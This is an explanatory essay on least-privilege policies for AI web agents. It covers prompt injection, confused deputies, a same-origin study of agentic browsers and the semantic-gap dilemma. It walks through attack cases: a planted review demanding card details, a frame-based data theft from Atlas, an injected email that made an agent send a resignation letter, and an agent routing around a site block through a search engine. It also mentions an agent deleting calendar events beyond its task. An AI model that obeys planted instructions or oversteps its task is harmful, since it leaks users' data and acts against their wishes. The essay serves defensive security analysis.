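# Least privilege for AI agents on websites: who writes the policy, and can an attacker influence it?

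## Web agents, prompt injection and inherited authority

A web agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read web pages and act on them for a user by clicking, typing and moving from page to page. Some agents are built into browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others, such as the framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. A user might ask an agent to book a table or fill a shopping basket, and the agent often does this in the user's own browser, which is already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

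Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent visits may be able to redirect it, and a redirected agent can do nearly everything the user could. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, would limit the agent to the permissions its current task needs. Applying that principle to websites requires rules about what the controls on each page do and which text on it comes from strangers. If people write these rules site by site, most of the web will have none. A program could instead work them out from each page, but it would also read any text an attacker had put there, and that text could influence the rules.

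### From page to click

The browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). Every heading, link, button and text box is a node in this tree, inside larger nodes such as a menu or a list of reviews. Scripts keep adding and changing nodes while the page is open, and many of these scripts come from companies other than the site's owner. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 per site among the top thousand sites.

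The code around the model, called the harness, then converts the page into input for the model. This input can be text, a screenshot, or both. The text comes from the DOM or the accessibility tree (a description of the page that browsers keep for screen readers and similar aids), with an identifier attached to each element. The model receives this input with the user's request and outputs an action and a target, such as "click element 1582". A model that works from screenshots gives a point on the screen as the target. The harness performs the action, captures the changed page, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

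A web agent's list of possible actions can be short. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds its system on BrowserGym, research software that offers actions on page elements, such as clicking them or filling them in, and actions for navigation and control. None of these actions lets the model run its own code on the page.

In a shopping example from Villa and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie. The shop is honest, but its product page mixes the owner's menus and purchase buttons with outside advertisements and customer reviews. Eve has written one of the reviews, in which she instructs agents to reply to it with the customer's credit card details. When the harness converts the page to text, it includes Eve's review along with everything else. Iqbal points out that after this conversion, an advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text.

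### Why planted text works

Eve's review is a prompt injection, which is text or an image in content the agent reads that leads the agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The term dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives Alice's request, the developer's rules and Eve's review as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), from which it predicts the next token.

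Developers label which parts of a model's input come from the user and which come from a tool, such as a web page, and train the model to give the user's text priority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label a passage carried. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a conversation in which some passages had the style of a model's own reasoning. The classifier rated those passages 85% likely to be reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the labels attributed the whole conversation to the user, so style outweighed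 the label. The effect carried over to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused roles least to 70% where it confused them most.

Researchers have not settled whether any training could close this gap. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible as long as instructions and data share one representation with no enforced separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation as an open research problem and classifies most current methods as best-effort heuristics. Neither position rules out an imperfect but useful defence.

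Measured success rates for prompt injection have fallen a long way. In late 2025 Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's report that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

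These are strong results, but Anthropic ran the browser tests on its own product, and outsiders have little to compare them with. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers, covering Opus 4.8 and its rivals, and found an injection test for browsers only in Anthropic's. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and Eve has no reason to attack at random. She also has to write her review only once for every agent that opens the page to read it. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares the problem to scams aimed at people and says it will probably never go away entirely.

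### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The damage a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is able to do. When Alice logs in to the shop, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The site treats any request carrying the cookie as hers, whether she or her agent pressed the button. An agent in that browser can therefore use her saved card, change her delivery address or reset her password, although she asked only for a bow tie. Permissions that a program has merely because it runs in the user's logged-in session are called its ambient authority. The security firm Trail of Bits, which carried out its own attacks on agentic browsers, warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that an agent without proper isolation exposes any data or service the browser can reach.

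Eve has none of this authority. She can post a review but cannot charge a card. Her attack needs a program that has the permissions she lacks and will use them on her behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. David C observes that developers can fix classical confused deputies, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that design can reduce the risk but not remove it. The practical advice that follows is to use ordinary, deterministic code to constrain what the system does, and to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker access to every tool the model has.

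David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is too strict for Alice, because her agent can hardly shop without opening pages that contain strangers' reviews. After reading one, it would have only a stranger's permissions and couldn't buy anything.

### What the same-origin policy covers

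Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. It stops code from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing content that belongs to another. For example, a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank account page open in another. The policy holds even if the malicious page embeds the bank's page in a frame, a window inside a page that displays a separate document.

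However, the policy only restricts what web pages can do to each other. A user can still copy an account number from one tab to another. An agent that operates the browser as a user does can do the same, and often needs to. In describing the security design of Chrome's agent, Google gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Google also acknowledges that an attacker who compromises an unrestricted agent has in effect bypassed the isolation between sites.

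Eve does not have to cross that boundary, because her review and Alice's account belong to the same shop. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a similar test case on a social network, where an injected direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile. The address and the profile field share an origin, so a rule about origins would not block the copying.

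### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven shipped products treat the same-origin policy. The two University of Washington researchers tested the latest stable versions by hand in late January and early February 2026. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages itself.

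The researchers built plain test pages on two domains. Each page stated that a fictional person liked certain animals, such as cats on an outer page and horses in a frame embedded in it. They then asked the agent which animals the person liked, and an answer that included horses showed that it had read the frame. Other pages varied their text according to a cookie, hid some of their text, or offered a text box and a password box. One page had instructions for agents to fill in both boxes, and the researchers asked the agent to take whatever actions the page specified. They counted a single success as a yes, and after a refusal they repeated the request at least three times in fresh chats.

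| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Types text at the user's request | Types text as the page instructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes, in Auto Browse mode | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
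| Brave Leo AI | no | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

Every agent saw pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user chose its logged-in setting. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password the page displayed as dots.

An agent that can read across sites and type can carry data from one site to another, and the researchers used this ability in Atlas to steal data. Their page embedded a frame from a second domain and instructed agents to include the frame's content in any summary, then enter the summary in a form that submitted itself. When the researchers asked Atlas to summarise the page, the frame's content went to the attacking site's server. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more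 worrying because sites seldom let other pages frame their sensitive content, but pages with sensitive content may well embed advertisements in frames.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack. The researchers found no working injection against them, but they did not aim to develop sophisticated ones. They concluded that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

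A "no" in the table can mean either that the agent was unable to act or that it declined to, and the tests could not always distinguish the two. Firefox passes its agent only the outer page's text, and only when the user clicks a summary button, so no wording on a page could make that agent type. Claude for Chrome was able to type but declined, which the researchers attribute to the model's guardrails, and a cleverer injection might get past those. The "yes" for Atlas also needs qualifying, because the user in that test had told the agent to obey the page, and the injection in the theft was simplified. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

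The products have presumably changed since then; Gemini gained the ability to type during the tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, whose funding came partly from Microsoft, which makes Edge, recommend in the paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the study's web page, they advise only caution.

A later study, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), built a benchmark to test for violations and again found them to be frequent. The study then modified BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to require approval before the agent sends data to another site. This check removed every violation on the benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%. It would not stop Eve's attack, which stays within the shop's site.

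### A case in a shipped product

OpenAI has published an attack on Atlas that resembles Eve's. The company had trained a language model to search for injections by testing each candidate on a simulation of the agent and revising it. In one attack the model found, the user has a malicious email in their inbox and asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. This happened in internal testing, and OpenAI used the exploit to harden Atlas. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that outside researchers also found injection flaws in Comet during 2025, and it found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet.

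Mail accounts are meant for sending email, and as far as the mail site could check, the agent had the user's full permission to send it. OpenAI advises users to run Atlas logged out whenever the task allows, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task requires. Logging out removes the agent's ambient authority, but also its access to Alice's saved card and address. Logging in only to the shop keeps those available, but also lets the agent do everything else her account there permits.

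## What least privilege means for an agent on a website

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Under one of them, the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Applying it to Alice's agent would remove the permissions the agent has but does not need. In the paper, a permission is a particular form of access, so permission to read a file is distinct from permission to write to it. In one example, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but cannot print a flight's full passenger list.

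The main purpose of least privilege was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. Two of the other principles matter just as much for a web agent: a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, and it should check every access. When refusal is the default, whoever writes the policy can list the permitted actions instead of trying to anticipate every harmful button on every website.

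### A program with no developer

On Android, the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, and each app's developer selects the ones the app needs. This works because most apps do a fixed set of things. The user can see the permissions when installing the app, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's permissions have to come from the user's request, because no developer declares them and there is no fixed program to analyse. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, and say that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on GitLab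 or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

The same action can also be necessary for one task and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. In one of its examples, a skill analyses a code repository and sends a report to an outside server. Sending the report is fine if the user asked to synchronise it, but excessive if the user asked only for a local summary of risky changes.

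An agent's permissions are easier to tailor to each task than an employee's. Companies usually assign employees permissions by job role because reissuing them for every task would be impractical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when the task is assigned, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues. Computing them correctly is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear which permissions a task needs, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended.

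### Sites, content and actions

A policy for a web agent can limit which sites it reaches, which content it sees and which actions it takes.

Limits on which sites an agent can visit are the easiest to state, but an agent can get around a badly placed one. One attack on OpenAI's Operator agent used a GitHub issue containing instructions to fetch the user's private email address from the site Hacker News and send it to the attacker. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious defence of blocking direct navigation to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A limit on sites therefore has to cover every way a page can load. Even then, as Villa and Tan note, it is too coarse to stop an attack like Eve's, which never leaves the shop's site.

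Limits on content determine what reaches the model. Sharma and Grossman (2026) observe in *AC4A* that an agent checking one calendar entry normally sees everything else on the page. Hiding the rest protects the user's private information. It can also remove text that an attacker could use to influence the agent. An agent cancelling a subscription, for instance, shouldn't need text from other customers or advertisers. The agent may still be able to infer hidden information from what remains visible. For example, an agent restricted to this week's calendar can infer next week's meeting if this week's entry is marked "weekly".

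Limits on actions determine what the agent can change. Sharma and Grossman separate reading, writing and creating, so that an agent can add a calendar event without being able to delete one. A policy can also restrict the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment.

If Alice has named the bow tie she wants, her agent needs access to the shop's site, its product pages and basket, and permission to search, fill the basket and place an order. It does not need the reviews, so a content limit would hide Eve's instructions. If that limit failed, the agent still could not post the reply Eve wants, because it is not permitted to reply to reviews.

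### When a permission is necessary

To apply the principle, a policy writer needs a definition of "necessary". Following Sharma and Grossman, let a permission be a pair of a resource and an action, such as the basket and "add". For now, let a policy be a set of permissions. A policy is sufficient for a task if at least one way of completing the task uses only those permissions. It is minimal if it is sufficient and removing any one permission would make it insufficient. Each permission in a minimal policy is task-necessary relative to that policy.

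The user's request has to define what counts as completing the task. If the agent's behaviour defined it, every action a hijacked agent took would count as necessary. A policy is sufficient if it allows at least one way to complete the task. The agent may still fail to find that way, or may try another that the policy blocks, and the user will then see the task fail.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a similar definition for agents that call programming interfaces directly. Xu defines a task as a fixed list of operations, and a set of permissions is sufficient if it unlocks all of them. Xu compares permissions by the operations they unlock because names can mislead. For example, a full-access permission includes everything in its read-only version, even though the two have different names.

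### When no policy is the least

A minimal policy exists if the list of permissions is finite and some selection of them is sufficient. A least policy may not exist, because it must also be contained in every other sufficient policy.

Suppose Alice wants the bow tie sent to her office, and the shop's checkout uses only the address saved in her account. The agent could edit the saved address, or it could place the order and message the seller with the office address. This gives two minimal policies:

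- place an order and edit the saved address
- place an order and message the seller

Each policy has two permissions, and the only one they share is placing an order, which would send the parcel to Alice's home. Neither policy is a subset of the other, so neither set inclusion nor counting permissions can determine which grants less privilege. An attacker who hijacks the agent could redirect Alice's later parcels under one policy and send her private details to a seller under the other. Someone has to decide which of these two kinds of risk is worse.

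A least policy exists exactly when the permissions common to all sufficient policies are themselves sufficient. Some systems guarantee this. *Repairing Inconsistent XML Write-Access Control Policies* (2007) studies partly specified rules for editing structured documents. If two ways of completing the rules are consistent, so is their overlap, so there is a unique least completion. On a website, a least policy may not exist, because the site often provides several ways to do the same thing.

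Xu measured how often the problem arises in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their programming interfaces. Between 30% and 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no unique minimum, compared with 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. For example, to read the settings of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent could use either a permission that covers 286 operations, including ones that change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across far more services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages do not measure how often agents meet the problem in practice. They also do not cover websites, where there may be several routes to the same result as well as permissions that bundle operations.

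A numerical privilege scale can hide the choice between permissions. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. In the two main modes of access, 67% and 74% of the pairs that could not be ordered had the same rating. In one such pair, both permissions were rated 4, although one reached 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. For a web agent, "least privilege" can therefore often mean only one of several minimal policies, chosen by a further judgement about harm.

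### Limits that depend on past actions

Many useful limits are conditions attached to a permission. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) shows how to include these in the ordering. One authorisation is narrower than another if its permissions are a subset of the other's and whatever meets its condition also meets the other's. Permission to place orders below 40 dollars is therefore narrower than permission to place orders below 50. Some conditions still cannot be compared. For example, neither a limit of one order up to 50 dollars nor a limit of two orders up to 30 dollars each is narrower than the other, because only the first allows an order of 45 dollars and only the second allows two orders of 25.

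Meng and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets an agent check out on Amazon only if the total is less than 50 dollars. As worded, this rule applies to each order separately, so an agent could place two orders of 49 dollars and spend 98 dollars without breaking it. If the user meant to cap spending for the whole task at 50 dollars, the policy does not enforce that cap.

The enforcement layer, the ordinary code that checks each action, can fix this by keeping a running total of spending, starting at zero. Before each order, it adds the price to the total. If the result is over 50 dollars, it blocks the order. Otherwise, it allows the order and saves the new total. The second 49-dollar order now fails, although it is identical to the first. If the task is to buy a single bow tie, a limit of one order below 50 dollars would be tighter.

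This makes the policy more than a set of permitted actions, because whether it permits an action depends on what came before. Policy A is narrower than policy B if B allows every sequence of actions that A allows. With this comparison, the earlier definitions of sufficient, minimal and least still apply.

An enforcement layer that remembers earlier orders can still let the agent overspend. If the agent submits orders in two tabs at the same moment, and the layer checks both before recording either, both will pass even if together they exceed the limit. The layer has to reserve the money for each order before releasing it. It also needs a rule for orders that fail or that Alice cancels, and it must keep the total if the agent restarts. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. With a spending limit, that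 result can be out of date as soon as the first order goes through.

### Vague requests

Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that buys a flight after a user asks it to "find a good flight". Buying was not necessary under the definition above, because the user only asked the agent to find a flight. Another of their examples is less clear. A user asks the agent to find room on a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. If the calendar is full, the agent cannot find room without changing something. An agent whose policy only lets it read the calendar would report that there is no free slot, which the user would probably want to know before any events are deleted.

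When a request has two reasonable readings, the definition gives a set of minimal policies for each but does not determine which reading is right. A cautious system can start with the reading that needs fewer permissions and ask the user before going further. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but it gives little reason to rely on users to catch the few bad ones.

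A user can also let a stranger define the task. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a request to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds an attacker's guide, the guide's steps become part of the task, including one that runs a malicious script. Running the script is then "necessary" in the sense defined above, so least privilege offers little protection.

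### Needs that emerge on the way

Even a clear request may not reveal everything the agent will need. The shop might ask Alice to log in again, or the bow tie might be sold only through a partner site. Villa and Tan note that the actions for a web task are often uncertain before it begins, partly because a site may offer several ways to do the same thing. A policy writer could grant every permission that might be useful, but most runs would then have permissions they never use. The writer could instead start with a narrow policy and extend it when the agent needs more.

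*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours permissions that adjust as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. But the reason for an increase often comes from a web page. Eve could write that customers must confirm their password to see a price. If the agent could extend its own policy because of that sentence, the policy would give no protection against her. The decision to extend it must depend on something she cannot write, such as the user's approval or a rule fixed in advance.

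Some increases in an agent's access are harmless and useful. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarising a GitLab issue finds that the issue depends on another and reads both. They suggest that this differs from a prompt injection in who wrote the text that prompted the change and in how far the change goes. Reading a second issue in the same project extends the agent's access slightly, while opening the user's mailbox would extend it much further.

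A follow-up request raises a similar problem. For example, after the agent has commented on issue 745, the user might ask it to summarise the issue. The system could erase the agent's context (the text it has accumulated) and derive a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses the information it has gathered. If the system keeps the context, it has to change the policy while the context still contains strangers' text. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open problem, and Meng and colleagues restrict their system to single requests for now.

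### Attacks that stay within the policy

In one version of Alice's task, she asks for the best-reviewed bow tie. If the shop shows average star ratings and she is happy to go by those, the agent still does not need the text of the reviews. If she wants a tie whose clasp customers describe as sturdy, the agent has to read the reviews, so even a minimal policy lets Eve's text reach the model. Villa and Tan propose making such content read-only, so that the agent can read a review but cannot reply to it. Eve's instruction to post Alice's card details would still fail.

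Eve may have a more modest aim, such as selling her bow ties. She can write a fake review that persuades the agent to choose hers. The agent would read the reviews, compare the products and place one order, as the policy permits. Villa and Tan put this outside the scope of least privilege. They regard fake reviews as a moderation problem that existed before web agents, and suggest that the model's reasoning is the better defence. The policy still limits the loss, because it allows only one order below 50 dollars and does not let the agent change the address. The worst purchase Eve can cause is an unwanted item below that price, delivered to Alice.

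The GitLab task has a similar gap. Permission to write in the comment box does not restrict what the agent writes there, so an injection could make it post a link to malware under the user's name. The policy could specify the exact text of the comment, since the user has said what it should express. This would not work if the user asked the agent to summarize the discussion in a reply, because the reply would have to draw on what strangers wrote.

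Two permissions can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose Alice asks her agent to check her order history and then review the ties she bought. The agent needs permission to read the history and to post publicly. An injection could make it copy her home address from an old order into the review. A policy that hid addresses in the history would prevent this, but one that granted access to the whole page would not. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge such limits, calling access control "necessary but insufficient". An agent that stays within its permissions can still choose the wrong action.

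### Detection and information-flow control

Detection is a different defence, in which a program reads the text and estimates whether it contains an attack. A detector might catch the malware link or the fake review, which a least-privilege policy would let through. If it misses an attack, the agent still has all its permissions. Least privilege does not depend on recognising the attack, and it also helps when there is no attacker, as with the agent that deleted calendar events to make room for a meeting.

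Information-flow control tracks data through a system and restricts where private data may go and what data from untrusted sources may influence. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already defines a related term, confinement, as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. In the order-history example, a flow rule could let the agent read the address and post a review, but keep the address out of the review. Like a spending limit, enforcing this rule requires a record of what the agent has done, but it also requires a record of where the data came from.

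Kim and colleagues describe an attack that a check on permissions alone would miss. A user asks an agent to search for news and email a summary to someone, and an attacker's article can put a phishing link into that summary. The permission check would allow both the search and the email because the user requested them. A flow check would detect that text from an untrusted website had reached the body of an email. The system that Meng and colleagues built checks only whether the policy permits a request, regardless of what text may have influenced it.

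In ordinary software, the code determines which data affects which result, but data flow is difficult to track through a language model because every part of its input can influence its output. Kim and colleagues handle this by dividing the agent in two. One part reads untrusted data and has restricted permissions, while the other has more permissions but receives an identifier in place of the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a test for agents with named tools such as "send email", the share of tasks completed securely rose from 28% to 56%, and no attacks succeeded.

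Alice asked for a tie with a sturdy clasp, chosen based on the reviews. A strict flow rule would prevent the reviews from influencing the order. Least privilege allows that influence but limits what the order can cost her.

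## Why a click has no fixed meaning, and the dilemma that follows

Some agents work through named tools instead of web pages. An email agent might have a tool called send_email, which takes a recipient, a subject and a body. Someone who has never seen the user's mailbox can tell from the name what the tool does and write a rule such as "send email only to addresses at the user's company". The enforcement layer then checks each call's recipient against the rule.

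To send an email, a web agent makes calls such as click(element=101). Villa and Tan point out that, depending on the page, the same call might instead post a public comment or reset a password. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents that control a whole computer, where the agent clicks a point on the screen and the same click could log the user in or delete data.

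The agent's other actions are no more informative than a click. BrowserGym's nine actions on page elements include pressing a key and dragging, but none is called "buy" or "delete". A rule that forbade clicking would stop Alice's agent from ordering the bow tie, but a rule that allowed it would also let the agent change her password.

A single operation can also take many clicks. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, give the example of a click that opens a date picker on the Alaska Airlines site, which is one step in searching for a flight. They report that booking travel or completing a checkout can take tens of interactions. To control purchases, an enforcement layer has to identify the click that places the order.

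### The semantic gap

Meng and colleagues call this difficulty the semantic gap, an older term in computer security. People state a policy at one level of abstraction, and the system has to enforce it at another. Alice's spending limit applies to a semantic action, an operation named by its effect, such as "place order", but the enforcement layer receives only a click at some position on the screen. Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets the agent click only at (246, 1023). The rule makes no sense, because what lies at that point depends on the site, its current state and the screen's resolution.

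*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that ordinary computers have less trouble with this because they are built in layers. The operating system can control which files a browser writes to, and the browser can control which cookies it sends to a website. Each layer deals with things that a rule can refer to. An agent turns a request in plain language directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between where a rule could refer to "place order". Even with a perfect policy, it would therefore still be unclear where to enforce it.

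Rules about low-level actions are also easy to bypass. An agent can reach a blocked site by searching for it, as in the Hacker News test, or by going back, switching tabs or pressing Enter on a link. Meng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list and block every sequence of actions that leads to a page, because there are so many. Blocking one navigation tool therefore does not satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system should check every access.

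A page can also change between when a program checks a click and when the browser performs it, so that the click lands on something else. Meng and colleagues cite such an attack on OpenAI's Operator.

They narrow the gap by checking the requests the browser sends to the site's server, which are often easier to interpret than clicks. For example, a request that submits data to GitLab's "ssh_keys" address adds a key that can be used to access the user's code. However, someone still has to work out what each site's requests do.

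### Web entanglement

A defence could look at the page around element 101 to find out what it does. In Alice's shop, the button's text and the heading above it might show whether it places an order or replies to a review, but the page also contains Eve's review. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem. To derive a policy, a defence has to separate the site's own structure from untrusted content, and separating them exposes the defence to the attacker's text.

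An agent with named tools can avoid this. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that such an agent can reason from its tool definitions without processing any untrusted content. Eve's text arrives only later, in the data a tool returns. But on a website, an agent has to look at the page to learn what it can do, and the page mixes the site's controls with strangers' text.

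Eve can also imitate the site's structure, for instance by ending her review with a line that looks like the heading of an official notice. Strangers' text can also be part of the genuine structure. In one of Villa and Tan's examples, the control for sending a direct message sits inside a profile section that includes a user's display name. If Eve owned that profile, she would have chosen some of the words a program uses to interpret the control.

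The semantic gap concerns what actions mean, and web entanglement concerns the mixing of site structure with attackers' text. Either can occur without the other. If the shop had no reviews, advertisements or other outside text, click(element=101) would still have no fixed meaning, but a program could safely read the page to find out what the click did. If the shop had reviews but every button had a reliable name that Eve could not forge, the enforcement layer could identify what each click did. Enforcing a policy that hid strangers' text would still require working out which paragraphs came from strangers, and a program that read the page to do so would also read Eve's review.

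### The argument in numbered form

Villa and Tan described the resulting dilemma in July 2026. Developers can mark untrusted regions or map page elements to semantic actions by hand, which does not scale, or they can derive policies dynamically, which exposes the defence to the attacks it is meant to prevent. Iqbal argued similarly in October 2026 that site owners cannot label all untrusted content, because third-party scripts add elements while the page is open and the owners do not always know what those scripts write. If a language model infers the labels instead, the defence again depends on a model's judgement.

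The numbered version below is a reconstruction, which makes the assumptions in Villa and Tan's dilemma explicit:

1. To enforce least privilege on a website, an enforcement layer needs to know what the controls do and who wrote each piece of content.
2. Either people write this knowledge down in advance, or a program derives it from the page at run time.
3. The knowledge that people write down does not cover the web.
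4. Any program that derives the knowledge from the page reads attackers' text, and that text can influence the result.
5. Therefore, no policy both covers the web and is independent of the attacker.

Here, a policy covers the web if it works on any site where a user might send an agent. It is independent of the attacker if nothing the attacker writes on a page can change what the policy permits.

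Suppose a policy covers the web. By premise 1, it requires knowledge about every site. People have not written that knowledge down for every site, so for some sites a program has to derive it from the page. An attacker's text can influence the result on those sites, so the policy is not independent of the attacker.

A policy that forbids everything is a loophole in this argument, because it works the same way on every site and nothing Eve writes can change it. The conclusion therefore has to be limited to sufficient policies, which leave the agent at least one way to complete its task. Premise 4 also has to be limited to pages where attackers can write. To benefit from that limit, a program would first have to know which pages contain no outside text.

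A browser could use handwritten knowledge for large shops and derive its policy only for other sites, which would confine an attacker's influence to those sites. The argument also leaves open how often an attacker would succeed and what she would gain. If Eve's text could only make the policy stricter, she could stop Alice's agent from buying a tie, but she could not obtain Alice's card details. It would be more dangerous if Eve's text could add permissions.

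### Where each premise could fail

Enforcement may need less knowledge than premise 1 requires. The system that Meng and colleagues built requires information about what requests do, but not about who wrote the page. If a system only hides strangers' text, it has to identify who wrote it and can ignore what the buttons do. This does not help the defender, because the argument holds equally if a policy needs only one kind of knowledge.

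A rule for tasks that only involve reading would be an exception, because it could need neither kind. By convention, GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, do not change anything on the site. An enforcement layer could therefore keep the agent on one site and block every other type of request, without knowing anything about the page. This would work only on sites that follow the convention and don't need other requests to display their content. It also wouldn't let Alice's agent place an order.

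Premise 2 fails if the knowledge can come from anywhere else, such as the user's request. Foerster and colleagues have a model write the whole plan, including alternatives for what might appear on the screen, before any part of the page reaches it. A second model still has to look at the screen to find the buttons.

Another possible source is the browser, which runs every script that changes a page. Iqbal's system records which script created or modified each element, without using a language model. Whether this record is enough depends on what "who wrote" means in premise 1. Eve typed her review, but the shop's server delivers it, and Iqbal's system trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver.

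The user could also supply the knowledge while the agent works, by looking at the page and approving each important action. Alice can probably recognise an order button, but this approach depends on her looking carefully every time, a weakness it shares with permission prompts.

Whether handwritten knowledge covers the web depends on effort and adoption, so the claim that it doesn't could be true now and become false later. Jiang and colleagues want websites to publish their functions as typed actions, semantic actions with defined inputs and outputs. Outside developers could also write them, as Jiang and colleagues did for more than ten websites. Meng and colleagues, whose system relies on descriptions of each site, note that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic.

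It also matters how much of the web a policy has to cover. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. Describing those sites would protect many tasks, but it would not meet the argument's definition of coverage.

Premise 4 makes two claims, and a single program for which either claim was false would refute it. One claim is that the program reads attackers' text. Villa and Tan use a labelling model, a language model that assigns trust labels or permissions to page elements. To decide whether a button is within the task's scope, the model receives the button and the elements that enclose it, but not the rest of the page. Nikolić and colleagues infer which regions are untrusted from HTML with its content removed. Premise 4 would not hold for either approach wherever it kept all of the attacker's text from the model and still produced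 the right labels.

The other claim is that the text can influence the result. Ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes, but an attacker can still mislead it. If a rule treated every link containing the word "buy" as a purchase link, Eve could get an unrelated link treated as one by typing the word in it. A language model can interpret context that such a rule would miss, but it may also follow Eve's instructions.

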